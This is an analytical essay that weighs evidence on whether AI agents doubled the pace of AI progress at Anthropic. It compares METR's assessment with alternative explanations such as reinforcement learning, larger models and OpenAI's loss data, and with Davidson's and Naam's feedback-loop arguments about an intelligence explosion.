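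That 70 per cent is large, and Lambert could reasonably cite it, but it doesn't settle the argument about takeoff. A loop can lose most of its input and still accelerate if each better model brings enough new labour. On Cotra's assumptions, going from twice the old pace to four times would take about five times as much labour again, and more if discoveries get harder. A better test of Lambert's view than the first doubling is whether Anthropic's next models can provide that much labour.

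### A late start on reasoning models

The hardest objection to answer about METR's account of the cause is that a similar speedup happened before, without AI's help. After METR's assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) that the pace of progress on the ECI had already roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That speedup was concentrated at OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025, and the change is visible even in the public ECI.

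Each company has sped up once, by about a factor of two. The frontier hasn't accelerated twice, to four times its original pace, which one might expect if AI agents had caused Anthropic's acceleration on top of the gain from reasoning models. nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation, that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year or so after OpenAI did.

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's capabilities. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's data, the best score of any model without reasoning training rose by only about seven points from May 2024 to February 2025.

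The objection also fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4, because if other companies had already sped up, including their models in the comparison would make Anthropic's change look smaller. Todd found a related effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the industry's growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the industry, even if neither company's growth was accelerating.

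METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist. It thought factors other than AI had mattered a good deal in late 2025, and its 80 per cent figure applies to October 2026. METR had also seen Anthropic's reinforcement learning metrics and how much compute went to each type of training, which nostalgebraist had not.

Another reply follows from Cotra's argument about easy discoveries. A single new method should give a burst of progress that fades, so a pace that stays high needs a growing supply of labour. OpenAI's record weakens this reply. By nostalgebraist's reading, the company kept up its faster pace after 2024, when agents weren't yet good enough to explain it. It could do so by putting more and more compute into reinforcement learning. Anthropic may have done the same, since a company can shift compute towards reinforcement learning without its total training compute growing any faster.

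Outsiders don't have enough evidence to choose between these explanations. The doubling is better supported than the claim that AI caused four-fifths of it, but nearly every conclusion about a feedback loop depends on that claim. One way to tell the explanations apart is to wait and see whether the acceleration lasts. dprkay guesses that reinforcement learning already takes a very high share of training compute, perhaps too high to double again. If so, an acceleration that came from raising that share should soon run out, while one that came from AI labour should not.

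### A bigger model and a steeper slope

A larger model might also explain the leap in scores with Mythos Preview, which *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested could be temporary. According to leaked information, Mythos belongs to a new tier of models, larger than the Opus line. If Anthropic used more compute for it than the trend would predict, progress could slow again once compute returns to the trend.

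The unreleased models in METR's assessment are evidence against a single step at Mythos, because they continue to climb along the steeper line. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz concedes that public data once allowed the single-step reading, since someone who looked only at released models could see the same slope before and after Mythos.

dprkay tried to rescue the idea by having Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with a jump at Mythos as well as a change in slope. The data fitted quite well, but the slope after the jump was still 1.63 times as steep as before. When the new trend began ten weeks after employees first got Mythos, to allow time for the model to affect research, the ratio was 1.69. So a larger model may explain part of the doubling but probably not most of it.

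dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic ran at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice that pace only recently. This would be worse news for Lambert than a steady doubling, since it means the acceleration was still building. dprkay also admits that the whole pattern may be noise that happens to match what people expected.

### OpenAI's figures point both ways

If agents have doubled progress at Anthropic, its closest rival, OpenAI, should have sped up too. Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's November data is a reason to doubt METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are nearly as good and its researchers use agents heavily, yet experiments per researcher have hardly increased. The companies may be pursuing different strategies, but that seems a weak explanation for such a large difference.

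Experiments are an input to progress, but OpenAI has also published a measure of the result. In November it released the pretraining loss of thirteen models on code it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast.

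In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that ordinary human effort explains the recent progress. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company could then apply those ideas in larger and larger runs, using compute that had been available all along. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. It is a good hypothesis because the timing fits and it doesn't depend on AI doing the research.

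The two companies' records are also difficult to compare. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which publishes Anthropic's loss curve, explains that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A company can therefore speed up on loss but not on the ECI, or the reverse. OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026, but its models' ECI scores did not. METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output. Many benchmarks reward good use of a long chain of reasoning, and a model might be worse at this than its predecessor even if it predicts text much better.

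### Naam's weaker loop

Six weeks before METR's assessment, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is to sustain itself. He expected very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but no sudden explosion, and he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. He added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be underestimating it too.

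His estimate is far more pessimistic than Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, in which the loop had a little under 60 per cent of the strength it needed. It is also hard to reconcile with METR's estimate. A loop with a fifth of the required strength would eventually raise the pace of algorithmic progress by about 25 per cent, and one with a tenth by about 11 per cent. If Cotra is right that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, and the loop alone is responsible, then it has between a half and two-thirds of the required strength.

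Naam could still be right, because a company can get more AI labour by building better models or by running its existing models on more chips, and only the first is part of the loop. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is separate from the compute that agents use. If Anthropic gave its internal agents many times more chips during 2026, as OpenAI did, much of the acceleration would have come from the extra chips. It would still count as acceleration due to AI in METR's sense, but the pace would fall back once the agents' share of the chips stopped growing. Figures on how much compute Anthropic's agents use would do much to settle this.

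In their August note, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examine whether language models have raised the rate of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. They use public records, which companies can't redact and which are independent of Anthropic's benchmarks and its employees' impressions. However, the number of recorded discoveries also depends on how hard people search. Two months after the note, OpenAI ran one model on thousands of mathematics problems, which would cause a sharp rise in any chart of mathematical discoveries. We could learn a lot from that rise about what the model can do, but not whether its successor will arrive sooner. Discoveries in algorithms are more relevant, though the most valuable ones are trade secrets.

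### Davidson's split verdict

A week after METR published its assessment, Davidson called it strong evidence for earlier automation of AI research, because AI was already better at the work, and improving faster, than he had realised. He considered it only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, which many readers had not distinguished from earlier automation.

He reached the second view by dividing the feedback loop into three links. In the first, more capable models provide more research labour. He now thinks this link is much stronger than he once thought, because a moderate rise in the ECI had brought a large increase in labour.

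Compute could be a bottleneck in the second link, from labour to total research effort. Yet progress doubled even though only labour had accelerated, not compute. Davidson thinks this rules out the strong bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse, such as the one in the top row of the elasticity table.

But the inference holds only if METR is right that AI labour caused most of the doubling. If reinforcement learning caused it, the strong bottleneck views could still be right. A modified version of them could also be right if agents mainly made each experiment more informative, because compute would then have been scarcer than it looked and AI would have eased the shortage.

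A doubling doesn't rule out a later compute limit or show how many algorithms work only in large training runs. METR found no bottleneck ahead, which Davidson counts as some evidence against the worry that many algorithms work only at that scale.

The third link runs from research effort back to more capable models, and he became only slightly more optimistic about it. Some recent progress happened because improvements were easier to find than before, as with reinforcement learning. The less of the acceleration sceptics like nostalgebraist credit to AI labour, the more they have to credit to research effort going further than anyone expected, which also strengthens the loop. Anyone who accepts that progress is faster has to raise their estimate of at least one link, unless they think the cause was a one-off.

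Davidson says the evidence for an explosion "doesn't feel overwhelming at all", and he is less convinced than the AI Futures team. He thinks automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress didn't keep accelerating after that. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic has already reached a twofold speedup while people still run most of the research.
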